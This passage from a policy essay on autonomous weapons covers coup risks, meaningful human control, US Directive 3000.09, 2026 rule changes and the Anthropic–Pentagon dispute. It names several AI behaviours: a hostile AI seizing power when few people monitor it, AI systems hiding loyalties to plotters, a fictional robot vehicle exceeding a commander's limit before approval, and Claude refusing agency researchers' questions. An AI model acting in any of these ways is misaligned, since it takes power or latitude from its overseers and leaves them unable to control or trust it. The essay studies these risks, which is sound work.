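2. Automated weapons can replace enough of those people.

3. A small group, or an AI system, can gain control of the weapons without the consent of many others.

4. Opponents cannot regain control, disable the weapons or wait for them to run down before the new rulers are secure.

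The first premise has good historical support. In August 1991, for example, members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards. But refusal is not reliable, since many coups have succeeded with a few loyal units while the rest of the army waited to see who would win.

The second premise is the weakest at present. Most of the howitzers and tanks described above still have crews, and nearly all the uncrewed platforms seen in trials and combat apparently relied on remote operators. Few of them would be much use for holding a capital. A drone boat, for example, cannot arrest a minister, guard a television station or get civil servants to come to work. But if a few thousand loyal people can do those jobs, the premise only requires machines to deter or defeat the troops who would have resisted.

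For the third premise, Davidson and colleagues describe three ways control could become concentrated. Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in a system that others trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. Among other remedies, they propose designing AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and auditing them for hidden loyalties. This is a fair reply to the assumption that automation must make coups easier. Unlike a conscript, a weapon with a well-designed refusal could not be bribed or frightened. But anyone able to rewrite the software could remove the refusal, a change no one could make to the consciences of a whole army at once.

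If the plotter is a hostile AI rather than a group of people, the argument also assumes that the AI would seek power against its operators' wishes and could plan well enough to get it. The attack on Hugging Face is slight evidence for this at most, since breaking into a company's computers is far short of controlling a country. A coup by human plotters could also give a hostile AI an opportunity to take power, because plotters who had replaced their soldiers with AI would have few people left to monitor it.

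### Four checks, and which of them automated supply would weaken

Separate networks make it difficult to take over an arsenal all at once. If howitzers, ships and drone boats use different command systems, an intruder or a hostile AI has to defeat each one, and the others may react in the meantime. This helps much less against a head of government or a general who already has authority over all of them. Automating supply would not directly weaken this protection, but buying the same software for every platform would.

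When operators must authorise fire remotely, a plot needs their cooperation, and this check is stronger the more operators there are. If each gun has its own operator, using a full battalion of 18 howitzers requires 18 people to agree. Under the K9A3 concept, a few operators could command all 18 guns, and plotters might find a few loyal people quite easily. Here too, the danger comes from cutting the number of operators, not from automatic loading.

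Neither an Archer nor a container launcher could fight for long without people to refill it. But a K9A2 howitzer with a full K10 resupply vehicle could fire for about a day and a half, at the daily rate its designers plan for, before anyone had to bring more shells. The need for people to resupply these weapons becomes a weaker check as machines take over moving ammunition from the depot to the truck and from the truck to the resupply vehicle. It was never a very strong check against a coup, which might be over after a few shots, or without any if the threat alone is enough.

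The best objection today is that even the most automatic guns and robots described above need people to restock and repair them. Mechanics, fuel drivers and ammunition plant workers would have to keep working for the new rulers, and any of them could refuse. Automated supply would replace the drivers and handlers first. Mechanics would probably be needed for longer because faults are so varied, although a force with plenty of spare guns could abandon the broken ones for a while. Even with today's level of automation, a strike by drivers and mechanics would take days or weeks to disarm a force that starts with full stocks of fuel and ammunition. Their refusal therefore protects better against a long military dictatorship than against the first days of a coup.

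## Arguments about what meaningful human control requires

A person who approves an attack can act as a check on it only if they know enough to refuse and have time to do so. "Meaningful human control" is the best-known name for this standard. The phrase is popular but hard to apply because people can support it while disagreeing about how much knowledge, time and power an operator needs. US policy instead uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the UN uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but these wordings raise the same questions.

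### Where the term came from

The term entered the debate in April 2013 with Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a British campaign group's paper on its own government's policy. A minister had promised parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a Ministry of Defence doctrine note from 2011 argued that an unmanned aircraft could one day fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly applied the law. Both statements could be true, because somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. Article 36 therefore asked for control that was "meaningful" and gave three minimum requirements:

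1. Information: the operator and planners know the target area, why the system has proposed a specific object as a target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.

2. Action: a person takes a positive step to start the attack.

3. Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

These requirements apply to each attack. One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful if the weapon carries out several attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

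That November, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information. This person is in the loop but has no real control. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, made this one of two premises behind the term "meaningful human control". The other is that most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all.

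The November paper also discussed shells such as BONUS, which search for a hot engine or a similar sign of a vehicle. A tractor or a school bus might show the same signs. Article 36 argued that a commander controls such a weapon through the description of the target, the size of the search area and the length of the search. If the area is small and the search short, the commander can reasonably be expected to know what else is in the area.

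Article 36 (2016) later explained that it had always meant the term to structure the debate, not to settle it. The term left open, among other things, what people must control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, listed the weapon system, its critical functions and individual attacks as possible answers. For example, a commander who can switch off a howitzer at any moment controls the system but may never have considered any of its targets.

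### Competing accounts

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how people use existing weapons and arrived at three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The design and testing of the weapon and the training of its operators must ensure effective control. In a statement to a UN meeting, CNAS (2015), which published their work, added that the weapon should be tested in a realistic operating environment.

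The third condition is valuable because it covers work done years before an attack. The Patriot crews of 2003 would probably not have met it because of their training. The second condition is harder to apply because lawyers disagree about how much the law requires an operator to know. A standard drawn from existing practice may also be too lenient on that practice.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract account in 2018. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines:

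- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons changed. A gun that is supposed to spare civilians must hold fire when a bus stops beside its target.

- Tracing: its actions trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

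Neither condition requires a button or a supervisor. A gun could meet both while nobody watched it, and a remotely operated gun could fail both if its operator followed software that nobody understood. The two conditions explain well why the person with the button and the light has no control. But the tracking condition is hard to test, because nobody can list in advance every reason that might matter. A program may also respond correctly in clear weather and fail in rain, as in the Dutch experiments on vehicle recognition.

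Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice and that it is not the only or best way to describe the human role. In her view, control is spread over the whole targeting process. Commanders set objectives, analysts study possible targets, planners and lawyers estimate the harm to civilians, and a pilot or gunner releases the weapon only at the end. A howitzer crew firing at coordinates may know almost nothing about the target, though others have studied it for days.

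This fairly describes how armed forces work, and it shows why looking only at the last person in the chain can mislead. It is less useful as a standard because it does not specify how much checking the whole chain must do. Each person can also assume that someone else has checked. For example, the planners of the Tornado's route in 2003 overlooked the Patriot batteries.

The newest proposal is to replace control with command. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) borrow from mission command, in which a commander sets a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They think requiring direct oversight of a machine defeats the purpose of making it autonomous. The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt, who suggested that commanders write directives in advance, much as patients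 leave instructions for future medical care.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional robot vehicle carrying an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report any route change that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message does not get through, but it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves afterwards.

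It can be sensible for an ambulance to exceed a limit when doing so serves its mission, and for people to judge the decision afterwards. A gun that behaved the same way might fire outside its permitted area, and the approval or reprimand would come after the shells had landed. Hepworth and colleagues do not recommend this, and they want machines to stay within tested bounds. But their framework is meant for autonomous weapons as well as other military AI, so it needs to distinguish clearly between limits that a machine may relax and limits that it must never cross.

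### Who answers for the deaths

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that some autonomous weapons would leave a responsibility gap. He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates. The programmers may have warned that the machine could make choices they did not foresee. The commander did not make those choices and could not predict them. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would make no sense. Sparrow concludes that nobody would be responsible and that using such a weapon would therefore be wrong.

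Hepworth and colleagues reply that a weapon is always deployed through a chain of human decisions. This is true, but Sparrow could accept it, since someone can take part in those decisions without deserving blame for the result. A better reply is that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon near civilians is to blame for taking that risk, whatever the machine then does.

This reply does not cover cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the weapon still killed a family, but such cases also happen with ordinary weapons, and people usually call them accidents. The practical difficulty is that with a complex weapon, the fault may be divided among so many people that no one's share seems to deserve punishment, as in the dispute over whom to blame for the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18. Sparrow's argument is a good reason to name a responsible person before anyone activates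 the weapon, but a weaker reason to prohibit every weapon that selects its own targets.

The argument from dignity is that a person should die in an attack only if another person has considered whether that death is justified. A machine that matches sensor readings to a description cannot make that judgment, so on this view it treats its victim as an object, even if it never makes a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was among those who made this argument in 2013.

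Critics answer that a soldier killed by ordinary shellfire has not been treated as an individual either, since the gunners never saw the victim. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a person at least considered that attack. The argument then survives, but it applies mainly to weapons that search for targets over long periods or large areas. If an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, defenders who still oppose it are accepting more civilian deaths for the sake of a principle that the victims may not share.

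### People as targets

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to spare civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes this law, argues that autonomous weapons can hardly be used against people without violating these protections.

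The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. Since users of an autonomous weapon do not know exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where, the paper concludes that they must judge every possible strike when they activate it. They can do this, it argues, only if the legal status of the possible targets is likely to stay the same until the strike. This condition is harder to meet for soldiers, who can become protected within seconds, than for tanks, which remain military targets from one hour to the next.

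The signs of this change are also ambiguous. Countries disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one preparing to shoot. Civilians are no easier to classify. According to the ICRC, someone who steals weapons from a base for personal gain remains protected, while someone who does it to help the enemy can be attacked during the theft. The two thefts would look the same on camera. Attacking people with many autonomous weapons that cannot recognise surrender might also break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

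In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* proposed banning autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target descriptions represent people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Tanks and warships often have people inside, but the target description would represent the tank or ship rather than the people.

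One objection is that ordinary artillery cannot recognise surrender either. A shell that is in the air for a minute can kill a soldier who surrendered after the gun fired. The ICRC can answer that someone chose the shell's target for that time and place, while an autonomous weapon may choose new targets hours after anyone last looked. This difference is real, but it is smaller when the weapon is active for less time. A weapon that searched one trench for ten seconds, just after an observer had seen soldiers firing from it, would not be very different from a shell. The case for banning even that weapon depends more on what might happen later. The ICRC also worries that police would use such weapons and that armed groups would acquire or modify them.

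### The case for letting machines fire

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known moral case on the other side. He argues that robots might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do, though he does not claim they would obey it perfectly. A robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It feels no anger or fear, and does not reinterpret new information to fit what it already expects, as the crew of USS Vincennes did. Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks proposed attacks against rules drawn from the law of war and blocks those that break them.

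Soldiers do commit crimes, so a fair comparison must use real soldiers, not ideal ones. But the first advantage comes from having nobody aboard, and remote control offers it without autonomous fire, because an operator in a safe building can also wait before firing. The second depends on software that can apply the law to what its sensors detect, and the recognition tests described earlier did not even measure whether programs could distinguish a fighting soldier from a surrendering one.

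Arkin's governor could still be useful if it could only block attacks. A person would approve each shot, and the software could block it if, for example, the target was too close to a hospital. This would add a check while keeping human approval, although operators might become less careful if they expected the software to catch their mistakes.

Hepworth and colleagues make the military argument against constant human supervision. A weapon under constant supervision needs a constant link, which the enemy can jam, and waiting for people loses the machine's speed. Both points are correct. But speed matters most against missiles, which even the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack. And as with drone boats, the risk of jamming is a weak reason to let a weapon find new targets.

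The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse its user from taking precautions. If another available weapon would have let a person stop the attack and reduced the harm to civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it instead. A commander could not simply argue that the autonomous gun was too fast to supervise.

Some governments think no new rule is necessary. In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that IHL was already sufficient to regulate these weapons. IHL applies to any technology, and even the ICRC argues that the law already prohibits weapons whose effects users cannot predict. But Article 36 replied that the defence ministry had read the same law as allowing fully autonomous attacks. Article 36 (2014) argued that the law already assumes human control and that states should make this an explicit requirement. Since governments disagree about which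 limits the existing rules contain, the claim that these rules are sufficient is not very convincing.

A new rule could have the same problem if its wording were vague. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful" unless it is refined. Cook proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment.

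### A howitzer and a 5 km square

Suppose a commander orders an uncrewed howitzer with 30 ready rounds to fire on any artillery piece it detects in a 5 km by 5 km area during the next two hours. None of the writers above discusses this case, so the answers below are inferences from their criteria.

What meaningful human control requires depends heavily on how the gun finds its targets. If a radar traces incoming shells back to their source, the howitzer will fire only at guns that have just fired. This is good evidence that they are hostile, but the radar cannot detect people living nearby. A drone's camera can find guns that are not firing and may also show people living nearby, but the drone's software could mistake farm machinery or a friendly howitzer for an enemy gun.

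The commander also has to judge what might enter the square. It covers 25 square kilometres, and a car at 50 km/h can cross it in six minutes. The order lasts two hours, so finding the square empty at the start is weak evidence that it will be empty in the second hour, unless roadblocks or fighting keep civilians out.

| Account | Artillery, with a working link | Infantry instead | Link lost | One command for all 30 rounds |
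|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No, unless the commander has considered the particular guns, for example one known battery | No | No, if new targets need fresh consideration | Only if all the targets belong to one attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes, if the commander knows the area and the gun has passed realistic tests | Very unlikely, for lack of information | Possibly, if the original decision allowed for it | Yes, if the commander knows enough about every likely target |
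| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes, if the gun responds to reasons to hold fire and someone understands it | Only if it also recognises surrender and wounds | Yes, if the gun still responds to those reasons | Yes, if it can stop between shots when the reasons change |
| Ekelhof | Depends on how well planners studied the area | Depends on the planning, but planners cannot foresee who will surrender | Depends on the plan for losing contact | Depends on whether planners assessed the effect of all 30 |
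| Hepworth and colleagues | Yes, within tested limits and a clear statement of intent | Not ruled out in principle | Yes, within limits set in advance | Yes, if the commander accepts the risk |
| ICRC | Only with civilians absent, effective supervision and strict limits on area, time and strikes | No | Only with a reliable way for the gun to deactivate itself | Only if every possible strike would be lawful |

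Most of these accounts would allow some version of the order in an empty desert. Article 36 is the main exception, because it asks why each specific object has become a target, and nobody can know that two hours ahead. In farmland with villages, only a very generous reading of the other accounts would allow it.

Changing the target to infantry makes the largest difference. An enemy howitzer is still an enemy howitzer when the shell lands, even if its crew has fled, but soldiers can surrender while the shell is in flight, and the blast can kill medics or civilians who have come to help them. The ICRC's proposed ban would rule out such fire however good the software is. Under the other accounts, a developer could at least try to show that the gun recognises surrender.

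If an enemy jams the link ten minutes into the mission, nobody can call off the gun's fire for the remaining 110 minutes, even if a column of refugees arrives. The gun could stop firing immediately, but then the enemy could disable it with a cheap jammer. It could continue, but it would be using increasingly outdated information. A compromise would be a permission to fire that expires after, say, five minutes unless an operator renews it. The gun would keep working through short interruptions, and the commander would need to predict the state of the square for only five minutes at a time. The gun would stop firing during longer interruptions, which is a real military disadvantage but an acceptable one if civilians might be nearby.

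Releasing all 30 rounds with one command makes it harder to correct a mistake. At nine rounds a minute, the gun would need about three minutes and 20 seconds to fire them. A shell takes roughly a minute to travel 20 km, so about ten would have left the barrel before anyone saw where the first one landed. If the gun needed a new approval after every three rounds, it would fire at most three shells at a wrongly identified target before a person had to look again.

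The ICRC counts each selection of a specific person or object as one attack, even if the weapon strikes it several times. A howitzer that fires thirty shells at one enemy gun could therefore be carrying out one attack. If it fired three shells at each of ten guns, that would be ten attacks, and the commander would have to judge all ten before activating the howitzer.

States have agreed on numerical limits before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons that release explosive submunitions, if there are fewer than ten and each one searches for a single target and can destroy or deactivate itself. A howitzer is not a cluster munition, but a similar rule could limit how many rounds one approval releases. Even if the targeting software malfunctioned, a counter in the firing circuit could enforce the limit by locking the gun after three rounds until a person unlocked it.

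## National rules and contracts on autonomous fire

A counter that locks a howitzer after three rounds is cheap to build, but an army will probably fit one only if required to. A legislature or treaty can require it by law, which holds until it is changed. A defence ministry can require it through internal policy, which a minister can rewrite or waive. A supplier can also insist on limits in a contract, but these bind only the two parties. Most detailed rules on autonomous fire are internal policy, and the fullest public example is American.

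### The American directive

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), bans nothing outright. An official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which can be single objects or a "specific target group" such as a particular formation of tanks. A general class, such as every tank of one model, does not count as a group. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. An uncrewed howitzer is therefore semi-autonomous if a commander orders it to fire on one known battery, but autonomous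 if the order covers any artillery piece in a 5 km square. The way the gun loads does not affect its classification, and the directive does not limit how many rounds it may fire on one order.

Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials check that a design allows for such judgment in "planning and employment processes", so a commander could exercise it hours before the gun fires, by choosing an area and a type of target. The rule is flexible enough to cover both Phalanx and a howitzer, but a military service can also use that flexibility to describe very slight human involvement as appropriate.

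The directive is most specific about testing. Weapons must undergo realistic trials against an adaptive enemy. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and ways an intruder could interfere, and must test again after software changes. A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further operator input. An uncrewed gun that has lost its link cannot receive that input, so it would have to stop at those limits but could keep firing within them.

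The 2012 version was stricter about lost links. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that the weapon would not select new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 version omits this requirement. A weapon built to select new targets in that situation would now presumably count as autonomous and need senior approval, so some protection remains, but officials can approve designs that the old rule prohibited.

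Before formal development, senior approval requires the agreement of the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Approval is required again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. These officials check the testing, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the protection against tampering, the operators' training and a legal review. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. Adding autonomous fire to an existing gun also requires a review unless the gun falls into an exempt category, a valuable rule because the change may not be visible from outside.

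The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover testing or the standard of human judgment, but the directive sets no expiry date for waivers. The deputy secretary also approved the directive and so can rewrite the rest of it.

Outsiders can hardly tell how well any of this works. The Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review by 2019, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and in January 2023 an official declined to comment on individual systems. The services may have built nothing that needed review, classed their weapons as exempt, or held the reviews in secret.

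### Which uncrewed weapons are exempt

Four categories of weapons need no senior review. The largest is semi-autonomous weapons. Another is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The other two cover autonomous weapons used for defense under an operator's supervision.

For bases and platforms with people aboard, the exemption applies to "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", which describes Phalanx well. The exemption for uncrewed platforms, added in 2023, is looser. It covers supervised weapons that attack "materiel targets" to protect "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels", and it does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be urgent. On a literal reading, a drone boat with a gun could be exempted from senior review more easily than a destroyer, even though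 the boat has no crew to protect.

This exemption has two limits. First, the target must be materiel, meaning equipment. This rules out a gun that picks out individual people, but the directive does not require the equipment to be empty. If a motorboat with three people in it approaches a drone boat, the gun might count as engaging the motorboat. Second, an operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition concerns how designers built the weapon, so a gun with a working stop command might still qualify while an enemy is jamming the link that carries the command.

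The table applies the wording to some uncrewed platforms. These are inferences from the text, not decisions by the department.

| Order to the uncrewed platform | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzer fires at a target an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Howitzer fires at the guns of one known battery | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Howitzer fires at any artillery it finds in an area | Autonomous | Required twice |
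| Drone boat shoots down drones attacking it; an operator can stop it | Supervised defence of a vessel | Not required |
| Drone boat does the same, but nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Required twice |
| Drone boat attacks any warship inside a "geographic fence" | Autonomous | Required twice |
| Ground robot fires at people it detects | Autonomous | Required twice |

Exempt weapons must still pass testing and legal review, and officials must document why a weapon is exempt. The directive does not apply to unguided munitions, which include the ordinary shells fired by howitzers and most naval guns. The sensible reading is that this excludes the shell but not a gun that chooses where to fire it. If such guns were excluded too, the directive would not need an exemption that fits Phalanx, whose rounds are also unguided.

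A weapon's category depends partly on how the department intends to use it. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the services field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Such a policy, like the password on the Super aEgis II sentry gun, is a restraint that someone could change quickly, perhaps in the middle of a war.

### What changed in 2026

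In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, or by about 3 September, and to review it every year. The directive had never been on a fixed schedule before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It may have issued one internally, since the law requires it to notify Congress of changes but not the public.

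The memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but its main purpose is to speed up their adoption. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could put American and allied forces at risk. He asked how the department would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or limited human judgment.

The department had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, the new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action while people monitor it, and suggests that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI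 does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may accurately describe current practice with AI, but it is stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons. It also cannot be true of every weapon, since Phalanx in automatic mode fires without a person's approval.

Other orders aim to speed up fielding. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September covers weapons against drones, a likely first use for automatic guns on uncrewed vessels. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should generally finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons. Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable for identical guns, but someone must notice when a software update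 or a new location makes the old review outdated.

Two days later Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The Army then issued guidance to accelerate "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles for fielding by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As with the Army's driverless launcher, "autonomous" may refer to the driving. In December, project leaders set near-term deadlines for the work, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

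The department has fewer people to enforce its safeguards than it planned. In October, GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on a survey of 10 officials, each from a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches these tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The tenets come from a memo, which carries less weight than a directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey is too small to give a failure rate for 300 projects, but it is good evidence that people building such systems do not always follow internal guidance.

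### Bills before Congress

Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer change them alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put such rules into its draft of the annual defence act. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the draft would write the human-judgment standard and the existing review process into law. It would also require:

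- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack;
- a fail-safe that allows manual control;
- records of the data and logic used to select targets;
- a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The first two would probably bar an uncrewed gun from operating when nobody can stop it, though much would depend on how lawyers interpret "supervision" when a link fails. The records would help investigators establish whether a person or software chose a target, and the register would document cases where a supervisor prevented a mistaken shot.

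In its draft, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The draft would forbid machines to make only one decision, whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has asked to cut by two-thirds.

Under the House committee's version, the department would update its own directive and keep more discretion. Democratic senators including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced separate bills, and Gillibrand's would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting. These are proposals, and Liang says it is uncertain whether the full Congress will pass the Senate text.

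### Other governments' positions

Few governments have published anything as detailed as the American directive. Writing about its 2023 revision, Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic listed Britain, China, Russia and Israel among the states that had resisted a new binding treaty while investing in military AI. These four states differ in their reasons and stated limits.

Britain's published policy, from 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepts that this can mean either real-time supervision or limits set in advance. A British commander could therefore argue that an uncrewed howitzer with a set area and time limit complies. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, on the Russian site 72news.ru, relays in one line a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets, but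 this is too little evidence to show that the policy has changed.

China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition of an unacceptable weapon has five parts: the weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must meet all five, the ban would not cover a gun with an off switch and would apply only to weapons that almost no army would want.

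Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons but wants each state to decide how. It considers existing international humanitarian law (IHL) sufficient. Israel also relies on existing law and argues that autonomy may make attacks more precise. Neither position would rule out the howitzer in the 5 km square. Both governments could answer that IHL still applies to every attack, but this leaves each military to judge its own weapons.

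In 2013, before almost any other government, Pakistan called for a ban on weapons that select their own targets. Such a ban would prohibit a howitzer that does so, however good its software was. But a call for a treaty does not set a national rule, so Pakistan's position does not show what its own forces may build while no treaty exists.

### Legal review under Article 36

Countries without a published policy may still have a legal duty to check new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

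More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Pakistan are not, so they have no treaty obligation under the article. The American directive requires legal reviews anyway. Weapons that need senior approval must have a preliminary review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. The United States can change that policy by itself, whereas a party to the protocol would have to withdraw from it to escape the duty to review weapons.

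But the article does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their findings, and no international body checks the reviews. Outsiders would therefore seldom know how careful a state's review was.

An autoloader matters in a legal review because it determines how much harm a targeting error could do before anyone stops the gun, though it would almost never make the gun unlawful by itself. For a K9A2 howitzer with nobody aboard, the reviewer would need to know how many of its 48 ready rounds one command releases and how long a remote supervisor would take to notice a mistake. The reviewer would also need to consider the ammunition, because a BONUS shell, unlike an ordinary shell, selects a target vehicle after launch.

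If software selects the targets, the reviewer also needs the software's error rates in the conditions where the army will use it. The Dutch tests in simulated rain and snow show how misleading error rates from clear images could be. The reviewer needs to know what the gun does when it loses contact, whether an intruder could fire it, and whether any physical interlock works independently of the software. Makers' brochures contain almost none of this information, so a country buying the gun abroad would have to require it in the contract.

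Even a good legal review takes place before anyone knows the details of a particular attack, so a gun that would be lawful in an empty desert might later fire near a village. The reviewer can approve the gun only for certain targets or places. Software updates are harder to deal with, because a howitzer approved as a remotely controlled weapon could be updated years later to select its own targets. It would be safest to treat such an update as a new weapon, as the American directive does by requiring a legal review of modifications.

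### Anthropic and the Department of War

Contract terms became a public issue in 2026 because the AI company Anthropic tried to keep limits on the US military's use of its model, Claude. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

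The phrase "any lawful use" does not rule out autonomous weapons, because American law contains no general ban on them. The main limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. Anthropic's terms were unusual because the department could not change them by itself. The department can reasonably reply that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses, and that a supplier might withdraw its help during a battle. A company's terms are also an unreliable safeguard for the public, since the company can relax them and the department can buy from a competitor.

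On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, rather than just letting the department's contract lapse. The designations allowed him to keep Anthropic's products out of other companies' defence work as well. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

Anthropic won in California, where on 27 August a federal judge permanently blocked the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The judge found that the law did not support the designation and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

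Anthropic lost in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The law behind that designation refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and the majority held that it does not require hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during combat could cost lives. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

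Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or wise. But the Washington ruling affects a proposal to guard against coups by training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not access the model after delivery. A supplier that builds in refusals now risks exclusion unless the department agrees to them. Trump's June memorandum adds to the pressure on suppliers by requiring contracts or other measures to prevent companies from disabling or changing a military AI system without government approval.

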